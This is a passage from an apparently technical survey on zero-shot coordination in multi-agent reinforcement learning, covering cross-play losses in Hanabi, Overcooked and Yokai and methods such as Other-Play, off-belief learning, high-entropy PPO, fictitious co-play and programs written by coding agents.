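In most of these experiments, the unfamiliar partners are agents from other runs of the same program. Wolski and colleagues found almost no extra loss when the programs differed too. They trained agents to play Yokai with Other-Play and independent PPO in 22 versions, with eight seeds each. The versions differed in details that two programmers might handle differently, such as the type of network, its starting weights, the number of layers, the discount factor and whether the learning rate falls over time.

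Eleven of the versions played well enough to compare. The 95% confidence intervals for the average XP score were 4.61 to 5.17 within a version and 4.75 to 4.94 across versions, so any extra loss from pairing across versions was probably small. The researchers used each seed in only one pairing per version to calculate these intervals, because the 28 possible pairs among eight seeds come from only eight independent runs.

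The result supports the usual test for Other-Play, which is designed to make separate runs agree. Methods not designed for this, including ordinary Q-learning, might be more sensitive to details of the program.

In the pool of Hanabi agents, IQL with hand prediction averaged 21.05 with its own method and 17.84 with the mixed group, so testing it only with other seeds would have overestimated how well it plays with agents trained differently. Plain SAD averaged 4.38 with its own method and 8.40 with the mixed group, so the same test would have underestimated it. Chirra and colleagues call a high XP score between seeds necessary but not sufficient for playing well with strangers. The SAD results suggest that it isn't strictly necessary, although 8.40 is still a poor score.

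Rainbow is the clearest case of agents that play well with partners trained from other seeds but fail with unfamiliar ones. Canaan and colleagues paired their five Rainbow agents with seven programs that follow simple written rules. Two of the programs were designed to play badly. The other five are competent and averaged 14.8 points when paired with one another, even though their rules differ. The Rainbow agents averaged 5.9 points with these five programs, compared with 18.8 with agents from other Rainbow runs. *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023) also reports that Rainbow agents fail with partners that use other strategies.

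The Rainbow agents did best with the two competent programs that play a card if it has at least a 60% chance of fitting. The other three play only cards that are certain to fit. This makes sense if Rainbow uses a hint to mean "play this card". A partner that accepts some risk will often play the card after one hint, while a cautious one waits for a second.

Canaan and colleagues also trained Rainbow with the rule-based programs as partners. One of these agents averaged 15.92 with its training partner but only 1.68 with a copy of itself, and another fell from 11.01 to 0.37. They suggest that such an agent learns to act on hints because its partner's hints mostly point to playable cards. But if the partner never acts on uncertain hints, the agent has no reason to avoid giving misleading ones. Two copies of the agent would then both give misleading hints and act on them.

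Tests with people are rarer. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a contest in which 21 people each played two games of Hanabi with each of seven agents, without knowing which was which. Cyclone won with an average of 16.5 points, beating Rainbow and finishing 4 points ahead of an agent trained with off-belief learning, a method whose separate runs do play well together. A person who knows few Hanabi conventions may score low with any agent, so these scores reflect the players' skill as well as how well the agents suited them.

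## Learning to play with a new partner after training

An agent that plays badly with an unfamiliar partner can resume learning by training with that partner. The pricing agents in the last section largely recovered their collusion this way, though slowly. An independent Q-learner can recover too, but in Hanabi this has taken far more games than a person could play.

### A steady partner and old habits

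If the new partner's policy stays fixed, the learner's environment is now stationary, and earlier games with this partner remain good evidence of how it plays. In this respect, learning is easier than in the original training.

Adapting to a new partner is difficult because the agent first has to unlearn its old values. Suppose an agent finished training in the matching game with entries of 1 for A and 0 for B, and its new partner always plays B. With α = 0.1, the entry for A after k failures is 0.9ᵏ. If the agent tries B once, the entry for B rises to 0.1, but the entry for A drops below that only after 22 failures. An untrained agent with both entries at 0 would choose at random and find B in two games on average.

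The agent also has to start exploring again. Otherwise the entry for A keeps shrinking but never falls below B's entry of 0, so the agent plays A forever.

In larger games, some of the old knowledge is still useful. A Hanabi agent has already learned which cards fit on the stacks, and mainly has to relearn what its partner's hints mean and how the partner will interpret the hints it gives. But the same network stores all of this, so updates for a new partner can damage skills that worked with earlier ones. This happened to the IQL agent that trained with a sequence of partners and stored no past games.

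### Adaptation regret

In *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, Nekoei and colleagues measured how quickly Hanabi agents adapt to new partners. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points that a learner misses along the way. For learner i and a fixed partner j, the regret after T games is

R(i, j) = T × C\*ⱼ − E[Σ Cᵢⱼ(t)]

Here Cᵢⱼ(t) is the pair's score in game t, the sum runs over all T games, and E denotes expected value. C\*ⱼ is an upper limit on the score with partner j. The researchers set it to 25, the maximum in Hanabi, but it could also be the best score any agent can reach with that partner.

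Regret combines the starting score with the speed of learning. Suppose one learner scores 15 in every game and never improves, while another starts at 5 and rises steadily to 24 over 100,000 games. The first then has a regret of 1,000,000 and the second 1,050,000, so the first looks slightly better. If both keep their final scores for another 100,000 games, their regrets become 2,000,000 and 1,150,000.

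The result also depends on the partners. Nekoei and colleagues wanted partners that play well but differently from one another, so they defined two measures for a pool of n partners. The strength of a partner is C\*ⱼ/25, where C\*ⱼ is now the score it can reach with a suitable teammate, and the strength of the pool is the average over its members. The diversity of the pool is

D = 1 − [1/(n² − n)] × Σ Cᵢⱼ/25

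where the sum runs over all pairings of different partners, in both seatings. D is 0 if all partners get perfect scores with one another, and 1 if they all score zero.

The researchers put together three pools of five agents, each with a strength of at least 0.94. The diversities were 0.48, 0.62 and 0.78. These are the scores within the middle pool, where OP stands for Other-Play and OBL for off-belief learning:

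| | IQL | IQL with OP | VDN | VDN with OP | OBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 24 | 19 | 21 | 10 | 8 |
| IQL with OP | 19 | 24 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| VDN | 20 | 15 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| VDN with OP | 10 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 0 |
| OBL | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 24 |

The 20 scores off the diagonal average 9.55, so D = 1 − 9.55/25 ≈ 0.62.

### Five learners in Hanabi

Nekoei and colleagues then picked one learner at random from each of the same five methods and trained it with each partner in a pool of agents that no longer learned. Off-belief learning could be expected to do best, because agents from its separate training runs play well together.

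All five learners needed millions of games to adapt to a partner trained with a different method. Even with careful tuning, none adapted well to a group of partners without playing thousands of games. The researchers compared scores at the start and next after 20,000 games, which would take a person more than 6,600 hours if each game lasted 20 minutes.

With the middle pool, the IQL learner had lower regret than the off-belief learner at first. The off-belief learner later overtook it and ended with a higher score, but the final gap was small, at most about two points. In most cases, IQL adapted as quickly as off-belief learning. The plain IQL and VDN learners also did better than their Other-Play versions, so a method that helps separate runs agree doesn't necessarily produce agents that adapt quickly.

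Part of IQL's early lead comes from the choice of partners. In the table, the IQL agent averages 14.5 points with the other four partners, while the off-belief agent averages 5. A learner similar to the off-belief agent would therefore start far behind and build up regret quickly, however fast it learned. In the two less diverse pools, the off-belief learner was behind after 20,000 games, but it had also started from a much lower score.

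The comparison is fairer with the most diverse pool, because the two learners started from the same score there. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, and off-belief learning overtook it after 200,000. This is better evidence that the IQL agent learned faster at first. But the researchers tested only one learner per method, so the difference could be peculiar to these two agents.

Whatever their original training, all learners adapted by independent Q-learning with the same settings. They differed only in the networks they started with, so the experiment compares starting networks rather than five ways of adapting. The results show that a network that plays well with other runs of its own method isn't necessarily a better starting point for Q-learning with a new partner.

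### Settings that speed up adaptation

Adaptation also depends on settings that researchers usually choose for the original training. Nekoei and colleagues varied four of them, for an IQL agent adapting to an off-belief partner and for the reverse case:

- Parallel games: The original program ran 80 threads with 80 games each, or 6,400 games at once. With fewer threads, the learner makes more updates per game, and 20 threads worked best. With only 5 or 10, adaptation got worse, possibly because the data became too uniform.
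- Replay buffer: The original buffer held 100,000 games. About 50,000 was best for the IQL agent, and 20,000, the smallest size tested, seemed best for the off-belief agent.
- Learning rate: The best value was about 0.0001, slightly higher than the original 0.0000625. Much lower rates slowed adaptation, and much higher ones probably made the learner overshoot.
- Batch size: Smaller batches helped the IQL agent, while the off-belief agent did best with batches of around 256.

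The preference for a smaller buffer fits the earlier finding that old data can slow a learner down. Here the partner never changes, so old games still accurately reflect how it plays. But many of them date from when the learner was still playing badly, and they may contain few of the situations that arise once the two begin to cooperate.

### Adapting through memory

An agent can also adapt without changing its network. Suppose an agent in the matching game plays many rounds in each episode, with a partner who always plays A or always plays B. It could play A in the first round and, if the partner plays B, switch to B for the rest of the episode. It then loses only one round with a partner who plays B, whereas the agent that had to unlearn its values lost 22.

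A recurrent Q-network could represent this strategy, because its values depend on the history. It would only need to assign B a higher value than A after a failure with A. But training with a single A-player doesn't reward switching, because the partner fails to play A only when exploring, and A is again the best choice in the next round. The agent has to train with both kinds of partner to learn to switch.

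Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. Here each task was a different partner, and the agent met a new one in every episode of 50 steps. The researchers used two games:

- In the lever game, both players score a point if they choose the same one of five levers. They can't reuse a lever until they have used all five, and each partner repeats its own fixed order.
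- In the speaker-listener game, the speaker sees which of five landmarks holds a reward and sends one of five messages. The listener then picks a landmark. Each partner uses its own code that links messages to landmarks.

Five levers have 5! = 120 possible orders, and five messages allow 120 codes. Each order or code defines one partner. The agents trained with 60 of these partners and were tested with the other 60. All agents used recurrent networks and learned with PPO.

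Agents whose network received their own previous action and reward averaged about 35 out of 50 with unfamiliar partners in both games. Their chance of a reward rose during the episode, as one would expect if they were working out their partner's code. Agents that didn't receive the reward as input scored below 10, the average for random play, because they couldn't tell whether their choices were working.

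The researchers also trained pairs of independent learners with the same kind of network, again using PPO, and compared them with the meta-trained agents:

| Agents | Lever game | Speaker-listener game |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners with their training partners | 48.75 | 38.80 |
| Independent learners from different runs | 13.80 | 10.42 |
| Meta-trained agents with copies of themselves | 49.28 | 30.26 |
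| Meta-trained agents from different runs | 30.02 | 30.84 |
| Meta-trained agents with independent learners | 32.62 | 25.63 |

The independent learners lost over 70% of their score with unfamiliar partners, even though their networks had memory. The meta-trained agents had trained only with pre-programmed partners, but they did much better when paired with these same independent learners. So memory helps an agent play with unfamiliar partners only if the agent has learned during training how to use it. The ability to adapt also came with a lower score in the speaker-listener game, where meta-trained agents scored about 30 with copies of themselves, compared with 38.80 for independent learners with their training partners.

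Charakorn and colleagues then varied the training partners. Scores with strangers rose as the number of training partners increased from 15 to 60. Agents trained with 60 partners chosen to be similar did just as well in training but much worse with the partners left out of it. Adapting to a partner is also unusually easy in both games, because every choice brings immediate feedback. In Hanabi, a player may have to wait several turns to find out whether its partner understood a hint.

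### Memory against weight updates

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of adaptation in Overcooked. They first trained agents with a pool of partners that had hidden preferences, such as avoiding dishes. One version then kept updating its network while it played 50 episodes with each new partner. CooT, a transformer (the type of network behind large language models), kept its network fixed and received a record of the last five episodes as input. The researchers had trained it to imitate agents that each specialised in playing with one of 36 partners.

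Across five kitchens, the updates raised the agents' average only from 56.16 to 56.33. CooT averaged 68.79 and made most of its progress in the first 15 episodes. When its partner was replaced with one that had different preferences, CooT recovered within six episodes. The agents that updated their networks weren't Q-learners, but the result fits the Hanabi experiment, where 50 games would have been a tiny fraction of the games needed.

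In two of the five kitchens, agents trained with the partner pool scored slightly higher than CooT, even without updates. The new partners came from the same training procedure as the old ones, so they may have differed in ways that training had already covered. In a test with 36 people, however, CooT averaged 63.5 points, while the best of three other agents averaged 53.0.

In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) used much less familiar partners. They trained agents on records of play with 80 learned partners per kitchen in OvercookedV2, then tested them with partners that followed hand-written rules. One of the methods they tested was the one CooT builds on. The agents' scores hardly improved over 100 episodes with the same partner. In familiar kitchens, the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4, and an agent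 that acted at random also averaged 7.4. Longer records of past play, larger networks and information about the partner's actions didn't solve the problem.

Some of these pairings could reveal little about adaptation. In four of the six kitchens, the most self-sufficient partners earned between 35 and 40 points even with the random agent, so a good teammate could add little. In the same four kitchens, the trained agents scored exactly zero with the two least helpful kinds of partner, so they had no rewards to learn from. But the agents also failed in the other two kitchens, and in one of them they scored below zero while the random agent scored zero. The contrast with CooT suggests that adaptation through memory depends heavily on whether the new partners resemble those from training.

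### Leading a partner to a better convention

So far, the new partner has followed a single convention, and the agent had to find out which one. A partner that can also adapt may be able to switch to a better convention than the one it starts with. Suppose two players have 20 rounds to match actions. The partner starts with an action that gives 2 points for a match, but would switch to one that gives 8 if it saw the agent play it. An agent that copies the partner immediately scores about 40 points. An agent that first spends six rounds testing other actions and then matches on the better one scores 14 × 8 = 112. If the partner can't switch, the same test reduces the agent's total from about 40 to 28.

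Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, trained agents to make this trade-off. Their method has three stages:

1. They train a pool of agents by self-play, each of which follows one fixed convention. The program sorts these agents into conventions by grouping those with similar cross-play scores.
2. They train a second group of agents with partners from several conventions but never from all of them. Each of these agents learns to adapt to a limited set.
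3. They train the final agent with both groups. It can't see which kind of partner it has, so it has to find out by playing.

The final agent uses a recurrent network and is trained with PPO. The simplest test game has eight actions and 20 rounds, like the example, and the fixed agents in its first stage were independent Q-learners. In the second game, two players have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, they build an object together and can choose among five production methods.

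Sriraman and colleagues compared the method with fictitious co-play, which trains an agent only with fixed partners of varying skill. The table shows how much of the best achievable score the agents reached when every convention had a different value. In each cell, fictitious co-play comes first and ConventionPlay second:

| Game | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Rule-based adaptive partners |
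|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 95% and 86% | 39% and 81% | 49% and 51% |
| Meeting at a landmark | 87% and 97% | 75% and 91% | 63% and 78% |
| Building an object | 53% and 63% | 18% and 67% | 28% and 68% |

The advantage with adaptive partners was largest in the building game, where two cautious players can get stuck waiting for each other to choose a production method. An agent that takes the lead breaks this deadlock. Results for fictitious co-play in this game varied widely across the five training runs.

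The fall from 95% to 86% in the matching game comes from testing partners that can't adapt. When such a partner followed the least valuable convention, ConventionPlay agents tried other actions for three to six rounds, while most other methods settled within one to three. The researchers put the loss at up to 5% of the score. Their figure is lower because it counts points. Losing rounds with a partner whose convention earns little loses few points, but those points are a large share of what that partner could have earned.

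The method needs a training pool that covers the conventions a new partner might use. In these games, the researchers knew the number of conventions and set the program to look for eight, six or five. In Hanabi, a code linking the five colours to the five positions in a hand has 120 versions on its own, and an agent would have to test for them with a limited supply of hints.

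## Which changes to training reduce the loss

Researchers have found several ways to make agents from separate training runs play well together. Each method removes a suspected cause of the loss, so its results also help show whether that cause matters. If XP rises while SP stays about the same, the cause probably mattered in that game, but if XP stays low, something else is causing the loss.

### Relabelling the game for each player

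Other-Play targets symmetry breaking. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). In 2020, Hu and colleagues replaced this goal with

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the symmetries of the game. This is the score an agent would expect with a stranger who is equally likely to follow any relabelled version of its partner's policy.

At the start of every episode, the program draws a new relabelling for each player and uses it to translate that player's observations and actions. In Hanabi, one player may see the red cards as blue while the other sees them as green. A code such as "a blue hint means play your first card" then fails during training, because the two players rarely see the same colour. The learning rule doesn't change, so researchers can add Other-Play to independent Q-learning or to any other method. In the lever game, Other-Play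 leads both players to choose the one lever that the rules distinguish from the others.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, the Q-learning method whose agents had failed badly when paired with agents from other training runs. They also tested an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or neither. They trained twelve agents for each version, using four network designs with three seeds each.

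| Training | SP | XP |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised XP by 12.8 points while barely lowering SP, so codes based on particular colours caused much of the loss, but a gap of 8.6 points remained. Card prediction helped even more, although it does nothing about symmetries. The researchers think it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. With Other-Play, agents with the simplest networks played almost perfectly with partners from other runs, while those with larger networks learned a wider range of strategies and agreed less.

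The researchers then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without knowing anything about either. Both agents played the same 20 decks. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points from games in which they lost all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks and tied on two.

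The self-play agent came from an earlier study, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference. The self-play agent also played badly with people even though it averaged 20.99 points with agents from runs that differed only in the seed, so a high XP score does not guarantee good play with people.

Other-Play works only for symmetries that the programmer has identified. Identifying them is easy for the colours in Hanabi and harder in a kitchen. Chirra and colleagues cite results for the OvercookedV2 kitchen Demo Cook Simple, where relabelling the ingredients raised XP only from 36 to 47 and lowered SP from 172 to 149. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) reached an XP score of 116.8 with Other-Play in the same kitchen, after changing the agents' view from a fixed map of the kitchen to one centred on the agent.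 With the fixed map, agents had formed conventions tied to particular places, which relabelling ingredients can't prevent. However, ordinary self-play reached an XP score of 104.2 in their program, and the margins of error overlap. Most of the improvement over the earlier results therefore came from the new view or other differences between the programs, not from Other-Play.

### When no option stands out

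In some games, Other-Play removes the arbitrary conventions and leaves the agents with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi and colleagues designed a game to show this. Two players see five cards, which differ only in colour and position. They have seven steps to consider the cards, then each privately chooses one, and they earn 1 point if they choose the same card. If each player sees the colours and positions in a different random order, no card stands out, and two players who can't communicate will match only one time in five.

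MATE gives the agents a way to agree during the game. Each agent's network has an attention map, a set of weights for how much it relies on each part of the image. At every step, the agent receives its partner's previous map, translated into the agent's own labelling. An extra training term pushes the agent's attention towards the objects that its partner will attend to next. The agents also train with Other-Play, so they can't agree to favour one colour.

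Over 48 seeds, ordinary PPO agents always matched with their training partners but matched only at the chance rate with agents from other runs. Other-Play agents were at chance with both. MATE agents matched in 87% of games with their training partners and 82% with agents from other runs. Without Other-Play, MATE agents always matched with their training partners but fell to chance with agents from other runs. Removing either the partner's map or the extra training term left the agents at chance.

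The comparison with Other-Play isn't quite fair, because only the agents with the attention channel could find out anything about their partner before choosing. But agents that had the channel and trained without the extra term still failed. Agents evidently need a signal whose meaning an unfamiliar partner can work out, and here that meaning came from the objects in view.

MATE also helped in a foraging task where two agents had to lift apples together, with eight apples to choose from and little time. Its XP was 0.446, compared with 0.229 for PPO. On Demo Cook Simple it reached 132.2. The two cooks' fields of view overlap for only about 262 of 400 steps in that task, which limits what an agent can learn from its partner's attention. The method requires a program that detects relevant objects during training and a partner that shares its attention map, which an ordinary Q-learner doesn't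 have. The researchers haven't tested the method with people.

### Reading past actions as if they were random

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds on independent Q-learning with parameter sharing but changes the Q-learning target. The learner interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, rather than learning what a hint meant in games with its training partner. At level 1, π₀ chooses at random, so the learner takes only the literal content from a hint. It still expects everyone to play well from the current move onward.

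In two-player Hanabi, one update works like this:

1. After history h, the agent chooses an action a, and the real game continues.
2. A second network, the belief model, draws a hand that the agent might be holding. It uses the probabilities that each hand would have if π₀ had chosen all past actions.
3. The program sets up an imaginary game with this hand and takes action a in it, for a reward r₁.
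4. The partner responds in the imaginary game according to its current policy, for a reward r₂.
5. The imaginary game has now reached the agent's next turn, with history h'. The target is y = r₁ + r₂ + max Q(h', a'; θ⁻).
6. The program moves Q(h, a) towards y.

An ordinary learner would take both rewards and the next history from the real game.

Suppose an agent learns at the start of a game that one of its cards is red. Only a 1 can be played successfully at that point, and three of the ten red cards are 1s. If its training partner gives this hint only for 1s, an ordinary learner finds that playing the card always works. For an off-belief learner, the card is a 1 in only about 30% of the hands it imagines, so playing it looks risky, and the agent learns to wait for more information. Its partner then learns to hint at the card's rank too.

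Only past actions should count as random. In the original cat and dog game, revealing the animal subtracts 5 from the score, and Bob gets 0.5 if he declines to guess. If Bob treats the light as random, a guess is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so he declines. Alice can then expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from revealing the animal, so she reveals it. If she also expected Bob's next move to be random, revealing would be worth (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5 = −4.83, so she would end the game. In the experiment, level 1 off-belief agents from all ten runs scored 5 with one another. Agents trained as the best response to a random partner ended the game.

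At level 2, the level 1 policy takes the place of π₀. Suppose a level 1 agent is twice as likely to give a red hint when the card is a 1. A level 2 agent then puts the chance of a 1 at

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 46%

instead of 30%. The hint now means more than its literal content, but this extra meaning comes from the level 1 policy and not from chance events in one training run.

Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given π₀ and a Boltzmann policy with a positive temperature, each level has exactly one solution. On the last turn, the values depend only on the rules and on beliefs fixed by π₀. These values determine the policy on that turn, which determines the values one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. The solution therefore doesn't depend on what the partners happened to try first.

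In Hanabi, the researchers trained five agents per level and also paired them with three other kinds of partner. One mainly used rank hints, one preferred colour hints, and one had learned to imitate how people played on an online platform.

| Agents | SP | XP | With rank hinter | With colour hinter | With imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
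| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents lose only 0.07 points with partners from other runs. These agents use independent Q-learning, so this is strong evidence that the method doesn't by itself cause the loss in Hanabi. The loss comes from what the agents infer from their partners' actions. Playing without conventions lowers the score by about three points, which higher-level agents recover while remaining compatible across runs.

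Other-Play agents did well with the rank hinter because it came from one of the Other-Play runs, but they scored only 4.05 with the colour hinter. Separate Other-Play runs consistently settled on rank hints for telling a partner to play a card, so testing them only with one another did not reveal how poorly they play with a partner that hints by colour.

Most of the improvement with the imitator of people came at level 2. Fukushima and Puphal found a similar pattern when they compared the convention gaps of agents and people for different kinds of plays. For conventions that both use, the average difference fell from 15.9 percentage points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2, and level 5 agents were not significantly closer to people. One round of reasoning about why a partner gave a hint seems to account for most of what the agents share with human players.

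Off-belief learning doesn't help when players move at the same time in a one-step game, since there are no past actions to reinterpret. In the matching game it is identical to self-play. A programmer can put the moves in order and hide the first one from the second player, who then assumes it was random. Both actions look equally good to that player. The method now gives a unique answer, but the players still have no way to agree on an action, so they match half of the time.

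It also needs a simulator that can start from imaginary hands, a belief model, and a new round of training for every level. Forkel and colleagues report that one run of their own six-level version for two-player Hanabi took more than 240 hours on a graphics processor, while a run of the simpler method they propose took a little over 40 hours.

### More randomness in training

Forkel and colleagues used ordinary independent PPO and changed one setting. They raised the entropy coefficient α, the weight of PPO's bonus for random choices, far above the usual level. After training, they made each agent always choose its most probable action.

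Their game with three actions shows why this can work:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 are each worth (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0.33 on average, and action 3 is worth 1. Agents that keep choosing at random for long enough therefore come to prefer action 3, the safe action. Without a bonus, the agents' early preferences for action 1 or 2 reinforce each other, as in the matching game.

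We can calculate how much entropy prevents this. With the bonus, the policies settle where each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), which is the Boltzmann formula with α as the temperature. Suppose both agents play actions 1 and 2 with probability p each. If one agent starts playing action 1 slightly more often than action 2, by a margin d, the other's values for the two actions differ by 4d. Its own margin then becomes about

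4pd/α

If α is greater than 4p, the margin shrinks each time and the preference disappears. α equals 4p when α is about 1.1. This agrees with the experiment, in which agents stopped breaking the symmetry somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2. At α = 1.2, agents play action 3 about 44% of the time and the other two 28% each. Choosing the most probable action after training gives a reward of 1 with any partner from another run.

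Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, the policy gradient leads to the same policy from any starting point, and this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes a table of policy parameters, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy gradients and steps of normal size. The researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake, but they still expect the result to hold.

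The theorem doesn't cover Q-learning. In one-step games, Boltzmann Q-learners have the same resting points, so a higher temperature should have a similar effect. In longer games, the usual Q-learning target assumes the agent will take its best action next, while the policy gradient accounts for the agent's actual random choices.

The bonus must also reward randomness only in the current choice. Suppose earning a reward of 2 led to an extra round with ten harmless actions. If the bonus counted future randomness, agents would have another reason to match on action 1 or 2, because only that would let them act randomly in the extra round.

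In Hanabi, the effect was large. The table compares a coefficient of 0.01 with one of 0.05, or 0.08 for five players:

| Players | Low entropy, SP and XP | High entropy, SP and XP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 and 15.45 | 24.48 and 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 and 3.57 | 24.48 and 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 and 0.31 | 24.34 and 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 and 0.32 | 23.32 and 21.27 |

These averages come from only four or five runs each, but the differences are far larger than the margins of error. The agents still learned independently and only with their own training partners, so neither feature makes arbitrary conventions inevitable. The outcome seems to depend on whether agents commit to a convention before they have compared the alternatives.

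Agents without memory needed much more entropy before separate runs agreed. Forkel and colleagues suggest that such agents depend on very specialised conventions, because a partner has to convey everything through the last observation. Short memory is therefore a less likely reason why Rainbow agents agreed across runs. Bard and colleagues' other explanation, heavy exploration early in training, fits the entropy results better. The evidence is indirect, since Rainbow uses Q-learning and the agents in the entropy experiments used PPO.

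High entropy fails when good play requires a reliable partner. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat and dog game, revealing the animal subtracts 3 from the score and ending the game adds 1. If Bob always guesses and is right with probability q, revealing scores 20q − 13 on average, which beats ending the game if q is above 0.7. If revealing subtracts 8 instead, q has to be above 0.95. Even then, the best policy that treats both signals alike reveals the animal and scores 2. But with enough entropy to prevent arbitrary codes, Bob makes too many mistakes in training, and Alice learns to end the game.

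The same problem probably affects Yokai, the cooperative card game. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when entropy was so high that the agents could hardly learn to play. In the version with nine cards and perfect memory, more entropy reduced the loss, but much of it remained. Chirra and colleagues cite a cross-play score of 4.1 for high entropy and 1.6 for ordinary PPO, both with a self-play score of 7.5.

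### Training with varied partners

Fictitious co-play addresses a different cause, unfamiliar situations, by training an agent with varied partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents by self-play with different seeds. They saved each agent before training, when it had reached half of its final reward, and at the end. Then they trained a new agent with all 96 saved versions as partners, keeping the partners' policies fixed. The fully trained partners follow different conventions, while the others stand in the way, put things in odd places or do nothing.

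The researchers used the original Overcooked and a policy-based learning method, not Q-learning. To find out which kind of variety matters, they also trained agents with only the 32 finished partners, and with 32 finished partners that had four different network designs. The table shows soup deliveries per episode, averaged over five kitchens and five seeds:

| Test partner | All 96 partners | 32 finished partners | 32 finished partners, varied networks |
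|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

All three groups of training partners came from 32 separate runs, so each had many chances to include different conventions. Adding partly trained versions of the same agents still more than doubled the score with the model of human play. This supports Gessler and colleagues' conclusion, from their experiment with varied starting points, that unfamiliar situations cause much of the loss in these kitchens. The larger number of partners may also have contributed to the improvement.

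Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with several kinds of agents. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred these agents to all the others, including one trained with a model of human play, which requires human data. In kitchens with two cooking pots, the fictitious co-play agents used both about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly preferred one. Some participants said that certain partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved out of the way.

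The results are much weaker in OvercookedV2, where conventions matter more. Chirra and colleagues cite figures for six kitchens, in which fictitious co-play agents from different runs averaged between 1 and 46 points. On Demo Cook Simple they scored 1, compared with 36 for ordinary self-play. In the four kitchens where self-play agents scored below zero with unfamiliar partners, fictitious co-play did better than self-play, varied starts and Other-Play. Some of this advantage may come from avoiding penalties, since an agent that does very little scores about zero.

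Fictitious co-play agents also scored only 22 with copies of themselves on Demo Cook Simple. A copy is an unfamiliar partner here because the agent trains only with the pool. But the low score suggests that the agents hadn't learned to handle the pool's conflicting signals. An agent can learn from varied partners that several codes exist, but it still has to work out which one its current partner uses.

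Hanabi has many more possible codes. Hu and colleagues found in 2020 that training a population of agents together didn't produce high cross-play scores. Training with a fixed group of five other Hanabi agents did help the independent Q-learner, though it somewhat lowered its self-play score.

Training the pool also takes a lot of compute, and Strouse and colleagues warn that complex games might need an unrealistically large pool. Later methods try to get more variety from the same number of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes two. Maximum entropy population-based training rewards the pool for varied behaviour. CoMeDi trains partners to score badly with one another, so that they learn different conventions, and adds a safeguard against partners that sabotage the game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*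 (2026) combines varied partners with varied environments.

### Programs written by language models

Coding agents wrote the Overcooked programs that kept nearly all of their score across runs, without training a network by trial and error. These agents are language models with tools for writing and running code. Chirra and colleagues gave them a description of the game and two hours to write each program. Every run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt, and the finished program played without help from the model.

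Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172 and 218 points with programs from other runs in the two OvercookedV2 kitchens where the cooks have to establish a convention during the game. Self-play agents had averaged below zero with unfamiliar partners in these kitchens. The programs watched how their partner behaved, signalled a convention of their own, and revised it if the partner didn't follow.

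Results in Yokai were similar. In the version with nine cards and perfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 7.0 both with copies of themselves and across runs, while no earlier method scored above 4.8 across runs. In a harder version with imperfect memory, the programs averaged 6.9 across runs and human pairs averaged 5.7, though the human pairs played only 25 games.

To test the effect of the goal, researchers kept the models, tools and time limit the same, but told the models to maximise a program's score with a copy of itself. They then selected the highest-scoring program. Under this goal, the more capable models achieved higher SP scores but also had larger gaps between SP and XP. When the goal was to play well with independent partners, the more capable models achieved higher XP scores. So searching for the best score with a familiar partner can produce specialised conventions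 even without reinforcement learning.

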